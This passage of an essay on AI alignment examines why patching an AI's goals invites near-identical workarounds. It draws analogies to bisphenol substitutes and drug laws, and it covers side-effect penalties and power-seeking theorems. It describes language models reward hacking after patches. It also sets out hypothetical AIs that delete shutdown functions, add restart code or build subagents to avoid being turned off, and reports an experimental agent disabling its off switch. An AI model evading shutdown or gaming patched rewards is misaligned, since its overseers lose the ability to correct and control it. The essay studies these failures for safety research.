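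Suppose the designers dislike this result and forbid any state with more than 4.2 of happiness. The optimizer now stops at exactly 4.2. The remaining resources allow at most 0.70 of beauty, so true utility can't exceed 4.90. The proxy still gives beauty no weight, so the optimizer has no reason to provide even that much, and the outcome is still worse than the starting point.

Neth also considers changing the proxy when further optimization begins to do harm. If the designers replaced happiness with the sum of happiness and beauty, the optimizer would go to the best state without a ban. But Neth points out that this requires people to measure the missing features, and the difficulty of measuring them is often why people used a proxy. That also helps explain why designers use patches, since it is much easier to forbid a bad result than to work out everything the score left out.

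### Whether the term only renames repeated specification gaming

The nearest unblocked strategy problem is repeated specification gaming. When an AI finds a way around a patch, it satisfies the literal wording of the patched specification but defeats its purpose, which is specification gaming by definition. Christiano's remark that "do X but not Y" is only one kind of ad hoc proxy also supports this classification. The narrower term is worth having only if it leads to different predictions or remedies.

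The nearest unblocked strategy problem predicts that the exploit found after a patch will often resemble the one before it. Knowing only that a system has gamed its specification once gives us no particular reason to expect this. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) provides some evidence for the prediction. The researchers simulated the way societies close loopholes, adding patches as language models found exploits. When they extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five environments, new loopholes kept accumulating throughout. Later low-scoring outputs often kept the same underlying exploit while appearing to comply with the patch's wording, including in environments about drug patents and credit cards. The paper attributes this to many patches changing the visible reward expression but not the mechanism. However, "often" is not a rate, and patches written to target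 the mechanism might have done better.

The narrower theory also predicts that a patch should hold when it covers every way of carrying out the exploit. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a coding environment where a model can pass without solving the problem only by editing a file. Comparing the files before and after catches every such edit, so a penalty can cover them all. Larger penalties also reduced reward hacking on tasks outside that environment, from 38% to 15% on one set of coding problems and from 14% to 3% on another. These results fit the prediction, though the remaining hacking shows that the penalties' effect didn't transfer completely.

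To test either prediction, researchers need to record whether a system keeps cheating after someone closes the loophole, because the overall rate of cheating doesn't show this. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of AI evaluation, recommends that reports of reward hacking include this information.

The case for separate remedies is weaker. Repairing the goal helps with a first failure as much as with a fifth. But designers who expect a series of related failures have reason to prepare for more than the first. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) introduces a method that looks for new exploits during training and updates the penalties to match. In clinical counselling and creative writing, it allowed longer training and produced better responses than the reward model alone. Retraining the reward model on the exploits already found did not prevent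 hacking. However, the method can't stop an exploit before it first appears, so the series can continue.

Another option is to forbid whatever makes an exploit bad instead of listing exploits. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) tests models with a policy that does both. The policy lists prohibited tricks but calls the list non-exhaustive, and it defines reward hacking as any approach that passes the evaluation without a correct, general solution. Under that definition, a new trick is a violation even if nobody anticipated it, but a model still has to apply the definition as intended.

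The term is therefore useful mainly because it predicts that the next failure will be similar to the one that was blocked, and that prediction depends on what counts as similar. Heroin and genetic modification, for example, are similar in their effect on the brain but very different as technologies. If researchers choose a measure of similarity only after seeing the second failure, they can call almost any failure similar to the first. To test the prediction properly, they would have to choose the measure before adding the patch.

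## Why human categories leave neighbours outside

People usually forbid things by category, such as drugs or vehicles, and these categories reflect the similarities that people care about. An optimizer compares individual plans by a score that may have little to do with those similarities. If a forbidden category leaves out a plan that scores well, the optimizer can choose it, even if someone who considers the category's purpose would think it very similar to the forbidden plans.

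### One word for many molecules

Yudkowsky illustrates the mismatch on Arbital with the word "poisonous". People think of it as a single scale from nonpoisonous to poisonous, but the set of molecules that don't poison people is very complicated to describe in terms of molecular biology. Methanol, which can blind or kill, has only one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms fewer than the alcohol in wine.

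Yudkowsky thinks people simplify their options in this way without noticing, especially along dimensions that matter to their values. "Do X, only not weird low-value X" therefore feels like a short instruction, and a system that keeps producing weird versions of X seems perverse. He agrees that the instruction would work if the system's concept of "low-value" covered everything that really has low value. But if human values are as complex as he believes, that phrase stands for an enormous amount of information.

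The article on patch resistance, also on Arbital, adds that the parts of this information are largely independent. Yudkowsky expects mathematical ability to have a common core, so a system that could prove several very hard theorems on its own could probably work out others. He sees no such core in human values, so a system that has learned not to drug people may have learned nothing about whether it is allowed to deceive them.

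Compression alone doesn't make a category leave out similar cases. Unlike a list of known poisons, "poisonous" describes an effect, so it already applies to molecules that nobody has made yet. But somebody has to find out which new molecules have that effect. Drug laws involve a similar choice between naming substances and describing their effects.

### Three kinds of gap

In the heroin story, the simplest gap comes from a category the programmers drew too narrowly. They forbid heroin and forget cocaine. People already have a category that covers both, so the programmers could have avoided this gap by using a broader word.

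Sometimes the word used in a rule is suitable, but nobody has settled where it stops applying. Suppose programmers forbid an AI to administer drugs, and it pays humans to administer them. One could say that the AI is administering drugs through its employees or that it is only paying wages. Nobody needed to choose between these descriptions before machines could hire people. More careful wording might have covered this case, but only if the programmers had thought of it.

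An optimizer may also find a plan for which people have no category. The AI's last plan in the story, altering human brains, is an example. "Giving drugs" doesn't fit it very well, since the brain makes the opiates itself. People who hear the plan can see at once that it is terrible and could easily name it afterwards, but they had no word for it to put into a prohibition beforehand.

These gaps overlap. A new happiness drug is missing from the programmers' list partly because the list is narrow and partly because the drug doesn't exist yet. But the distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A broader word can extend the ban to cocaine. For the hired humans, the designers must decide what they want, and for the altered brains, someone must first imagine the plan.

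### Boundaries that nobody has settled

In 1945, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term *open texture* for unsettled boundaries. In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) explain that a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the facts nor the word's established use determines whether the word applies. In Waismann's example, chemists find a substance that looks like gold and passes every chemical test for it, but gives off a new kind of radiation. The existing definition wouldn't settle whether to call it gold.

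Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people can agree to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. Open texture is harder to remove because nobody knows beforehand where the doubt will arise. Shapiro and Roberts quote the philosopher Simon Blackburn's example of the word "mother", which caused little difficulty while the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Once technology separated the two roles, it was no longer clear which woman the word referred to. Speakers can decide the new case or coin terms such as "gestational mother", but some open texture may remain.

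Waismann considered the objection that substances like his strange gold don't turn up. He replied that they might, which was enough for his point about language. The objection is reasonable for ordinary speakers, who can use a word for centuries without encountering a case it neither clearly covers nor clearly excludes. It is weaker for an optimizer, because if a prohibition lowers the score of every clear case, the unclear cases keep their full scores, and a capable system has an incentive to create one.

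The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to rules. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*, he considers a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. It clearly covers cars, buses and motorcycles, but it may or may not cover an electric toy car. Hart argues that legislators can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't decided exactly what they want. Those who made this rule put quiet ahead of the use of cars, but didn't decide whether it also matters more than children's enjoyment of toy cars. Someone has to decide that when the case comes up, and the decision makes the rule's aim more definite.

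Hart also considers freezing the meaning of "vehicle" in advance, so that anything with certain features counts whatever the consequences. This makes the rule predictable, but it settles future cases "in the dark". A penalty written into a goal specification has the same drawback. The program that applies it will classify the toy car one way or the other and may not flag the case as new.

Hart thought that rules nevertheless have a core of clear applications. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) describes how the legal theorist Lon Fuller disputed even this in 1958, insisting that a rule's language alone could never determine a legal outcome. The argument about patches doesn't need Fuller's stronger claim, because an optimizer can avoid the clear cases and look for solutions where it is unclear whether the rule applies.

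Some categories have far fewer borderline cases than others. Hart observes that a rule against killing works well because very few circumstances change how we regard a killing, and the exceptions, such as self-defence, are easy to describe. Designers can expect a prohibition to work better where one recognizable feature makes nearly every case bad.

### Bisphenol A and its substitutes

A category can also have an exact boundary and still leave a harmful neighbour outside. Bisphenol A (BPA) is a single chemical with a known structure, so there is hardly any doubt about what counts as BPA. Manufacturers have long used it in thermal paper to develop the colour when a printer applies heat. The European Union (EU) classifies it as a substance that may damage fertility, and regulators have identified it as an endocrine disruptor, a substance that interferes with hormones.

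In 2014 France proposed restricting bisphenol A (BPA) in thermal paper because of the risk to workers, mainly cashiers. In 2016 the European Commission decided to ban thermal paper containing 0.02% BPA or more by weight, from 2 January 2020. The European Chemicals Agency's *The use of bisphenol A and its alternatives in thermal paper* (2020) tracks what manufacturers used as the deadline approached. The table gives the amount of paper on the EU market in thousands of tonnes, with market shares in brackets.

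| Colour developer | 2014 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisphenol A | 247 (58%) | 237 (48%) | 136 (29%) |
| Bisphenol S | 64 (15%) | 104 (21%) | 187 (39%) |
| All others | 115 (27%) | 150 (31%) | 154 (32%) |

Between 2018 and 2019, the amount of paper made with BPA fell by about 101,000 tonnes. Paper made with bisphenol S (BPS) rose by about 83,000 tonnes, and paper made with all other developers rose by less than 4,000. The agency had to estimate which developers some imported paper contained. But the European Thermal Paper Association, whose members had about 65% of the market, reported an even sharper change, with BPS paper rising from about 52,000 to 131,000 tonnes.

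BPS and BPA each have two hydroxyphenyl groups (carbon rings with an oxygen and a hydrogen attached) and differ in the bridge between them. But to count as a nearest unblocked strategy, BPS must also be bad for the same reason as BPA. Rochester and Bolden (2015), in *Bisphenol S and F*, reviewed 32 studies of BPS and another substitute, bisphenol F (BPF). In laboratory tests that compared the substitutes directly with BPA, BPS averaged 0.32 times BPA's potency in mimicking the hormone oestrogen, with results from 0.01 to 0.90. BPF averaged 1.07 times, with results from 0.10 to 4.83.

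Rochester and Bolden conclude that both substitutes are as hormonally active as BPA, but on average BPS looks more like a weaker version of the same hazard. Animal experiments also give reason for concern. Zebrafish kept in water containing BPS laid fewer eggs, and fewer of them hatched. These results don't measure the harm that receipts do to cashiers. A later review, *Neuroendocrine Disruption of Reproduction by Bisphenols and Phthalates*, cautions that researchers still know much less about the substitutes' effects than about BPA's.

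A category based on one harmful effect can also be too narrow. *Fluorene-9-bisphenol is anti-oestrogenic and may cause adverse pregnancy outcomes in mice* concerns another relative of BPA, the substitute BHPF, which strongly blocks oestrogen's action instead of imitating it. A rule against bisphenols that act like oestrogen would not cover it. Since BHPF does harm by a different route, it isn't a clear case of the nearest unblocked strategy, but it would still be a poor replacement.

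#### Restricting the class

Regulators call the replacement of one harmful chemical by a similar one "regrettable substitution". The EU has begun to restrict bisphenols as a class. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/3190* (2024, amended February 2026) covers materials that touch food. It defines a bisphenol by its structure, as two hydroxyphenyl groups joined by one bridging atom, which may carry other groups. With specific exceptions, it bans BPA and any other bisphenol that the EU officially classifies as having certain serious hazards. It also removes BPS from the list of substances that manufacturers may use in food-contact plastics.

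A new bisphenol therefore fits the definition as soon as a chemist makes it, but the ban applies only once the EU has classified it as hazardous. *Regulatory information*, from Ineris, a French institute that studies industrial risks, lists BPA, BPS and TBBPA as the only bisphenols with an official EU classification. BPF isn't among them, despite its laboratory results.

The EU could avoid this delay by banning every substance with the structure, but that might forbid many harmless ones. When ECHA (2022) and the member states assessed 148 bisphenols together, they recommended restricting 34, and said the number could change because data on some of them were missing. For toys, the EU has chosen a list that doesn't depend on classification. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025) includes a section on bisphenols prohibited in toys, and the campaign group HEJSupport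 gives the number as ten in *EU to ban EDCs, bisphenols and PFAS from Toys* (2025).

The EU's restriction on thermal paper still doesn't cover BPS, according to Ineris. Leatherbiz's *Germany to resubmit bisphenols restriction dossier in 2027* (2026) reports that Germany proposed a wider restriction on bisphenols, withdrew the proposal for major revision, and plans to resubmit it in 2027. The planned scope includes BPS, BPF and thermal paper, according to European Outdoor Group's *REACH Annex XV*.

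Switzerland banned both BPA and BPS in thermal paper from 2020. *Evaluating the efficiency of the 2020 ban of BPA and BPS* (2023) found that the share of thermal paper containing BPA fell from 82.2% in 2013–2014 to 10.8% in 2021. The share containing BPS rose from 3.1% to 19.1%, but the ban covered BPS, so this was a failure of compliance rather than a gap in the category. In 2021, 60.3% of the paper used Pergafast 201, a developer that isn't a bisphenol. The study concludes that the ban was effective because less toxic alternatives proved workable. Patching a category can succeed when an acceptable option performs nearly as well as the harmful ones.

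### Whether learned systems share human categories

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that designers would need great effort to teach a system a category like "poisonous". Language models seem to weaken this assumption, because they learn such words from text without being given definitions. Some philosophical support for learning categories this way comes from Ben-Yami, who criticizes Waismann for apparently thinking that only definitions can draw boundaries. If ordinary use draws them too, a model trained on that use may learn boundaries that nobody has written down. For example, a model that has learned what heroin is has probably also learned that cocaine is similar.

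But a system that has a category may still misapply it to unusual options. To use invented figures, suppose designers screen plans with a model that wrongly approves one bad plan in 10,000. If they test it on 1,000 bad plans, it will probably make no mistakes. If an optimizer then searches a million bad plans that all score higher than any acceptable one, about 100 will pass the screen, and the optimizer will choose the highest-scoring of those. More could pass, because a strong search tends to select strange plans, and the model may be less reliable on them.

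Open texture is another limit, because a model can match human usage perfectly and still have no answer where people have never settled whether a word applies. It might predict what people would decide if they considered the case, but Hart's account suggests that they would be choosing between interests, and different people might choose differently. The model therefore has a reason to ask people before it acts.

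A system may recognize that a plan involves drugging people and still choose it, if nothing in its score or training gives that fact enough weight. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use a named exploit, the models that still cheated may have misunderstood the prohibition or disregarded it. By contrast, Qwen3-235B-Thinking failed to recognize the gridworld's shutdown tile, mistaking it for an item to collect.

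Researchers could separate these failures by asking people, and the same model in a fresh conversation, whether the chosen plan breaks the rule. If both answer yes, the model probably had the right category and didn't act on it. If people answer yes and the model answers no, their categories differ on that plan. If people disagree, the designers haven't yet decided what they meant to forbid.

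## Prohibiting means and prohibiting outcomes

A prohibition can apply to means, which are actions such as "the AI administers heroin", or to an outcome, whatever causes it, such as "an unwilling person has heroin in their blood". Most of the patches in the heroin story banned particular actions, so the AI could get much the same result by using a machine or paying a stranger.

Suppose an AI runs a warehouse and its score is the number of parcels it ships. To make room, it stacks pallets in front of a fire exit. If the designers forbid pallets there, it can use crates, or order so much stock that the workers have nowhere else to leave their trolleys. If the designers instead require the exit to stay clear, all three plans break the rule.

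### Why a perfect outcome ban would work

A nearest unblocked strategy is, by definition, bad for the same reason as the forbidden one. If the designers state that reason exactly in the ban, and the system can tell which plans it applies to, the ban covers every such plan, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Greater capability doesn't help the system get around the ban, because any cleverer plan that blocks the exit is still forbidden. The system could still do something that is bad for a different reason, such as driving its forklifts too fast, and the designers would need a separate ban for that.

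Real outcome bans are less effective, partly because someone has to define the outcome and something has to detect it. If the rule requires one metre of clear floor in front of the exit, the AI will tend to leave exactly one metre, which may be too little for a crowd. If a camera checks the floor, the AI can also pass the check by turning the camera. In practice, the designers have then banned a detector reading, and the AI has new ways to change it.

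A broad ban also forbids some good actions. For example, an engineer may need to block the exit for ten minutes to repair its lock. The designers can make an exception for repairs, but then the AI has a reason to schedule many repairs.

Another difficulty is that almost any action has some chance of leading to the forbidden outcome. Any pallet might fall in front of the exit. If the AI may not take any risk, it can't move anything, and even standing idle isn't safe, since a worker might block the exit. The designers therefore have to accept some risk. If they allow a 0.1% chance per action and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one blocked exit could reach about 63% after a thousand actions. A limit on the total risk avoids this, but the AI then needs accurate estimates of very small probabilities.

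The hardest question may be who is responsible when other people act. Suppose a worker leaves a trolley at the exit because the AI has set such a heavy workload. A ban on only what the AI does itself would not apply here, but a ban that covers everything anyone does gives the AI a reason to control the workers.

### Side constraints and minimized violations

The philosopher Robert Nozick discussed a similar choice in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He held that rights are *side constraints*, which limit what anyone may do in pursuing any goal. He contrasted this with the view that minimizing rights violations is a goal, which permits someone to violate rights "in order to lessen their total violation in the society" (quoted in the University of Virginia's *Nozick on Rights*, 2019).

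Pomona College's *Nozick on Rights* gives the example of a sheriff who can execute one innocent person to prevent a riot that would kill ten. If the sheriff aims to minimize the killing of innocent people, he has a reason to carry out the execution. If the right not to be killed is a side constraint, he is not permitted to carry it out.

Some philosophers find side constraints puzzling, since anyone who thinks killing is so terrible should seemingly want as few killings as possible (Philosophy Etc, a philosophy blog, 2005). According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2022), Nozick answers that adding up violations misses the point, because each person is an end and nobody should use them as a tool for others' purposes.

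Designers have to consider how each kind of rule can fail, even if they don't settle this dispute. A side constraint on the warehouse AI, "do not block an exit", still allows it to cause other agents to block one. The AI may also accept so many orders today that every plan for tomorrow involves blocking an exit, because accepting orders doesn't itself break the constraint.

"Minimize the number of blocked exits" covers both of these cases, but it can permit the AI to cause some harm to prevent other harm. The AI could block one exit on purpose if that stopped the workers from blocking two others, or it could lock the workers out of the building. It would be acting on its own predictions, so a wrong prediction could lead it to cause harm that prevents nothing.

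A rule between these two would count what other people do because of the AI, but not what they would have done anyway. The AI would then be responsible for trolleys that people left in front of the exit because of its workload, but would have no reason to prevent ordinary carelessness. Applying such a rule requires comparing the world with how it would have been if the AI had acted differently. Researchers working on side effects have tried to make this comparison precise.

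### Penalties for side effects

A side-effect penalty is a very general outcome ban. It doesn't mention exits, vases or drugs, but lowers an AI's score for disrupting the world in ways that its task doesn't require. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, illustrate the aim with two cases. An AI that is crossing a room should walk around a vase, even if the shortest path goes through it. An AI that is making an omelette should break the eggs. Breaking the vase and breaking the eggs are both irreversible, so a constraint against irreversible changes would rule out the omelette too. Krakovna and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the reward for the task:

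$$r - \beta \, d(c, b)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $c$ is the current state of the world, and $b$ is a *baseline*, the state used for comparison. The function $d$ measures how far the world has departed from the baseline, and $\beta$ sets how much that matters. Their proposed measure, *relative reachability*, is

$$d(c, b) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \max\{0,\ R(b \to x) - R(c \to x)\}$$

where $N$ is the number of possible states, the sum runs over all of them, and $R(y \to x)$ measures how easily the AI can get from state $y$ to state $x$, from 0 (impossible) to 1. The formula gives the average loss of access to possible states.

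Suppose a robot can stand on the left or the right of a room, and the room contains a vase that is either intact or broken, which makes four possible states. If the robot does nothing, it can still reach all four. If it breaks the vase, it can reach only the two states with a broken vase. Counting each state as reachable (1) or unreachable (0), the penalty for breaking the vase is 2/4, or 0.5, before multiplying by $\beta$, and the penalty for walking around it is 0.

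Suppose the short path earns 10, the path around the vase earns 9, and $\beta$ is 4. Breaking the vase leaves a score of 8, so the robot walks around it. If an omelette also earns 10 and breaking an egg incurs the same penalty, the robot scores 8 for making the omelette and 0 for doing nothing, so it breaks the egg.

In an example with two vases and eight states, relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.5 for breaking one vase and 0.75 for breaking both. A cruder measure, based only on whether the robot can get back to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in either case, so after breaking one vase the robot would face no further penalty for breaking the other. Relative reachability is better, but in this example each further vase adds only half as much to the penalty as the last, and the tenth adds about 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that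 people value, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. That might help, but it brings back some of the work of specifying what people value.

#### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduces a related method, attainable utility preservation, which uses goals instead of states. The designers give the AI a set of extra goals that it isn't asked to pursue, and the method penalizes each action according to how much it changes the AI's ability to achieve those goals, compared with doing nothing. Breaking factory equipment, for example, interferes with every goal that requires the equipment.

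The extra goals needn't include what the designers really want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and as few as five were enough to produce cautious behaviour. They think this works because the ability to achieve one goal tends to go along with the ability to achieve many others. If so, a designer can protect something without naming it, which the patches in the heroin story couldn't do.

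#### Known failures

Much depends on the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines in small grid environments.

| Baseline | What the penalty compares with the current state | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the AI began | The AI takes a sushi dish off a conveyor belt so that a hungry customer can't eat it |
| Inaction | The world if the AI had never acted | The AI earns its reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts the vase back and lets it break |
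| Stepwise inaction | The world if the AI had skipped only its latest action | If the AI is driving on a winding road, skipping an action means a crash, so spilling coffee in the car costs nothing |

The sushi and vase failures occurred in experiments, while the driving case is a thought experiment. Scores ranged from 0 for the undesirable behaviour to 1 for the best possible behaviour. With no penalty, an AI scored 0.8 in the sushi environment and 0.98 in the vase environment. Relative reachability with the starting-state baseline reduced the sushi score to 0, and some versions with the inaction baseline reduced the vase score to 0, so the penalty caused the bad behaviour. In another environment, where the shortest path permanently traps a box in a corner, relative reachability raised the AI's score from 0 to close to 1.

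In the sushi failure, the AI tries to prevent changes that other people would make anyway, much like the AI that interferes with nurses. In the more peculiar vase failure, the AI undoes the good effect of its task because that effect also counts as a departure from the baseline. A medical AI with this kind of penalty might cure a patient, collect its reward and then let the disease return.

Designers also have to decide whether to penalize only losses of ability or gains as well. If an AI is about to be shut down, disabling its off switch increases what it can achieve, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage this. In tests with the inaction baseline, the AI disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses, but not when it counted gains too. However, penalizing gains can make it harder for the AI to bring about changes that people want.

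Even with gains included, Turner and colleagues found that the version of their method that learns without a model of its environment still disabled the switch, because it looked only one step ahead and the shutdown came later. In their simplified calculation, looking one step ahead gives a penalty of 1, while comparing with being shut down gives about 250 at the discount rate they used. Looking further ahead helps only with effects that occur within the period the AI examines.

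The strength of the penalty matters too. In Turner and colleagues' environments, an AI with a penalty weight above 1 never finished its task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adapts the method to adjust this weight while the system runs, and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This replaces a guess about the right weight with a measured rate of undesirable outcomes, but someone still has to recognize those outcomes when they happen.

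The successive baselines resemble a series of patches, but the researchers changed what the penalty measures instead of just adding sushi and vases to a list of exceptions. They could check the results because their environments were tiny. Calculating relative reachability exactly means covering every pair of states, which isn't practical in larger environments, and Krakovna and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out other bad incentives.

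### Lists, classes and effects in drug law

Governments have tried increasingly broad bans on making and selling new drugs. The simplest law lists forbidden substances and leaves others legal. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, compares the result to a game of "cat and mouse", in which sellers respond to each ban by slightly changing the drug's chemical make-up.

At the end of 2025, the European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA) was monitoring 1,050 new psychoactive substances, or recently emerged mind-altering drugs. According to EUDA's *European Drug Report 2026*, countries reported 50 of them for the first time that year. Twenty-seven were cannabinoids, which act like the active compounds in cannabis. One family began with HHC, a modified form of a natural cannabinoid that sellers marketed as a legal alternative to cannabis. HHC came under international control in December 2025, and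 sellers now offer HHC acetate and HHC-P as replacements. But 40 drugs in this family had already appeared in Europe by the end of that month, so the international ban can't explain most of them. Earlier national bans and ordinary competition between sellers may have contributed.

Makers of amphetamines and MDMA also get around bans on ingredients. They use "designer precursors", which EUDA describes as chemicals that closely resemble controlled ingredients and usually have no known legitimate use.

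#### Banning a class

Legislators can broaden a list of banned substances by also banning whatever resembles them. The US Analogue Act of 1986 covers substances intended for human consumption that are substantially similar to certain controlled drugs in chemical structure and in effect. It covers new molecules without naming them, but a court may have to decide afterwards what counts as similar, much as courts do with general anti-avoidance rules in tax law. The consumption condition also gives sellers a reason to label their products as unfit to consume.

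A class rule can avoid some of this uncertainty by defining a family of structures. China, a major source of new drugs and their ingredients, began controlling fentanyl-related substances as a class in May 2019. It introduced similar controls for synthetic cannabinoids in July 2021 and for nitazenes, another family of powerful opioids, in July 2025.

EUDA's evidence suggests that such controls can be effective against the chemical family they name. After the 2021 rule, the supply of synthetic cannabinoids from China to Europe fell, and the two dominant compounds became much harder to find. There are now signs that production has moved to Europe, where Dutch authorities seized more than 107 kilograms of one of those compounds in 2024, so producers may have relocated instead of changing the molecule.

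In Europe's opioid market, nitazenes have largely replaced fentanyl derivatives since 2019, and another family, the orphines, has appeared more recently. The three families differ in chemical structure, but all are opioids and can stop people breathing. The newer drugs aren't necessarily safer, since nitazenes and orphines can be hundreds of times more potent than heroin. The EUDA has preliminary evidence that China's 2025 rule may substantially reduce the supply of nitazenes, and the agency names orphines as a possible replacement. Between June 2024 and January 2026, five EU countries reported 18 deaths with confirmed exposure to orphines.

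EUDA concludes that controls in Europe and in source countries have helped to reduce the number of new substances that appear each year, especially in the families they target. But the total quantity of drugs can still rise. EU countries reported a record 55 tonnes of new psychoactive substances imported or seized in 2024, up from about 41 tonnes in 2023. Five substances made up almost 90% of the 2024 total.

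#### Banning an effect

The United Kingdom went further with its *Psychoactive Substances Act 2016*, which covers any substance that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system, unless the substance is exempt. A new molecule with that effect is therefore covered whatever its structure.

The Act's definition of a psychoactive substance is so broad that, without exemptions, shops could not sell coffee. The exemptions include alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, and ordinary food and drink, according to Kangs Solicitors, a law firm. Barrister Blogger's *The Psychoactive Substances Act is a bad law* (2016) argues that the wording probably still covers air freshener, flowers and incense, though nobody expects the police to arrest people for selling flowers. The Act also ignores whether a substance does any harm, so it bans something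 easier to define than the outcome that legislators presumably cared about. It is still partly a ban on means, because it forbids acts such as producing, supplying and importing a substance, but not possessing one for personal use outside places such as prisons.

Defendants challenged the definition in court. According to the Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018), some argued that nitrous oxide (laughing gas) wasn't psychoactive or that the exemption for medicines covered it, while others disputed that synthetic cannabinoids were psychoactive. The courts rejected all these arguments.

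The review found that the Act had largely ended open sales. Police identified 332 retailers that had stopped selling the drugs, and most British online sellers closed or stopped selling them before the Act took effect. Use fell considerably among adults, mainly because fewer people aged 16 to 24 took the drugs. Repeated bans on individual molecules had not achieved these substantial effects.

After the ban, street dealers became the main source of new psychoactive substances, particularly synthetic cannabinoids, and use in prisons continued or increased. Some vulnerable users seem to have switched to traditional drugs. Deaths involving new psychoactive substances fell in England and Wales but rose significantly in Scotland. Because the ban applied to the whole country at once, the Home Office had no comparison group and couldn't show conclusively which changes the Act had caused. A later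 review, *The United Kingdom's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (Humphries, 2022), criticizes the gap between politically expedient legislation and real reductions in harm.

New substances also kept appearing in Britain, although the evidence came from a small number of samples. The Home Office suggests two possible reasons. Britain's older drug law still lists particular substances and carries heavier penalties, so producers benefit from keeping their products off its list even if the 2016 Act covers them. Producers also sell to other countries, where a new molecule may still be legal.

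## Incentives that survive each patch

A drug ban can stop the sale of one substance, but people still want drugs, so sellers still have a reason to look for another. An AI's instrumental incentives, such as its reason to stay switched on, can similarly outlast a patch.

### The shutdown button

Arbital illustrates this with an AI whose designers write a shutdown function into its code. Once the AI can modify itself, it deletes the function, because it can achieve more of its goal if nobody turns it off. The designers then subtract a million points if the AI deletes the function or prevents it from operating. The AI leaves the function alone but writes another one that restarts the AI after the shutdown. The designers next subtract a million points if the AI continues to operate after a shutdown, so it builds a subagent, a separate system that pursues the same goal while the AI is off.

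To see why the penalties achieve so little, suppose the AI expects someone to press the button. It will earn 1,000 points if work on its goal continues afterwards and 200 if the work stops. It loses 1 point for the effort of deleting the function, 5 for writing the restart function, and 50 for building the subagent. At first it deletes the function and earns 999. After the first penalty, it can still earn 995 by writing the restart function, and after the second, it can earn 950 by building the subagent. The two penalties have reduced its score by 49 points, but it still gains 750 by getting around the shutdown.

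In this example, a patch ends the series only if every remaining way around it would require the AI to give up more than 800 points. For example, an AI that can't build a subagent would have no way around the second penalty, and the designers would seem to have solved the problem until the AI became more capable.

Repairing the goal would have helped in the heroin story but might not help here. An AI with an excellent definition of happiness could still make more people happy by staying on, so it could have the same reason to avoid shutdown. Its goal would also have to give some weight to letting people turn it off.

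### Why different goals favour the same steps

Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* compares AIs with very different goals: making paperclips, making diamonds, keeping a single button pressed for as long as possible, and building a flourishing civilization. All of them could do more with extra matter and energy. A type of strategy is *instrumentally convergent* if the best strategies for most goals are of that type.

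An AI can seek resources or survival without a separate drive for either, just as people buy plane tickets because they want to go somewhere. The programmers whose chess program favored the edge of the board could delete the mistaken bonus for the queen's position. But an AI that avoids shutdown to make more paperclips may have no term for survival in its goal that its designers could delete.

Arbital also warns that a step isn't convergent just because it would help. A $20,000 plane ticket would get you to San Francisco, but you would do better to buy one for $400. A claim about a broad type of strategy, such as acquiring resources, is therefore more likely to be true than one about a particular method, such as mining them with pickaxes. Patches tend to be too narrow because designers forbid the particular method they see, while the incentive favours any method that gets the same result.

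### What the power-seeking theorem proves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved a version of this claim for simplified worlds. Each world has a finite number of states, and the agent moves between them by choosing actions. A reward function assigns points to each state. The agent follows an *optimal policy*, meaning it always acts in the way that earns the most reward.

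Suppose a robot can either shut down permanently or enter a hallway and then settle permanently in room A or room B. It maximizes its average reward in the long run, so only where it ends up matters. There are six possible reward functions that give 3 points to one of these three outcomes, 2 to another and 1 to the last. Shutdown gets the 3 points in two of them. One of the rooms gets the 3 points in the other four, so the robot does best by staying on in those cases.

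To judge whether "most" reward functions favour an action, Turner and colleagues take any reward function, reassign its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting versions favour each action. They prove that an agent maximizing its long-run average reward tends not to end up in any particular state where it could stay forever, if it can reach another such state. An agent can't leave the shutdown state, so it tends to avoid entering it. Here "tends" means only that at least as many versions favour avoiding the state as favour ending up there.

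They also prove a result for agents that care more about the near future. It says that an action that keeps more options open is optimal for at least as many versions as one that keeps fewer, under two conditions:

- The larger set of options must contain a copy of the smaller one, so that swapping the labels of some states would turn the smaller set into part of the larger. For example, a corridor with two rooms contains a copy of a corridor with one.
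- At the point of choice, the agent must have no third action that leads to any of the same states.

Turner and colleagues connect these results to power, which they define as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V_R^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V_R^*(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state $s$ under the reward function $R$, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the agent gives to future reward. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over its current state, and averages over possible reward functions. The fraction at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the robot's shutdown state has a power of 1/2. The hallway has a power of 2/3, which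 is the average of the larger of two such numbers.

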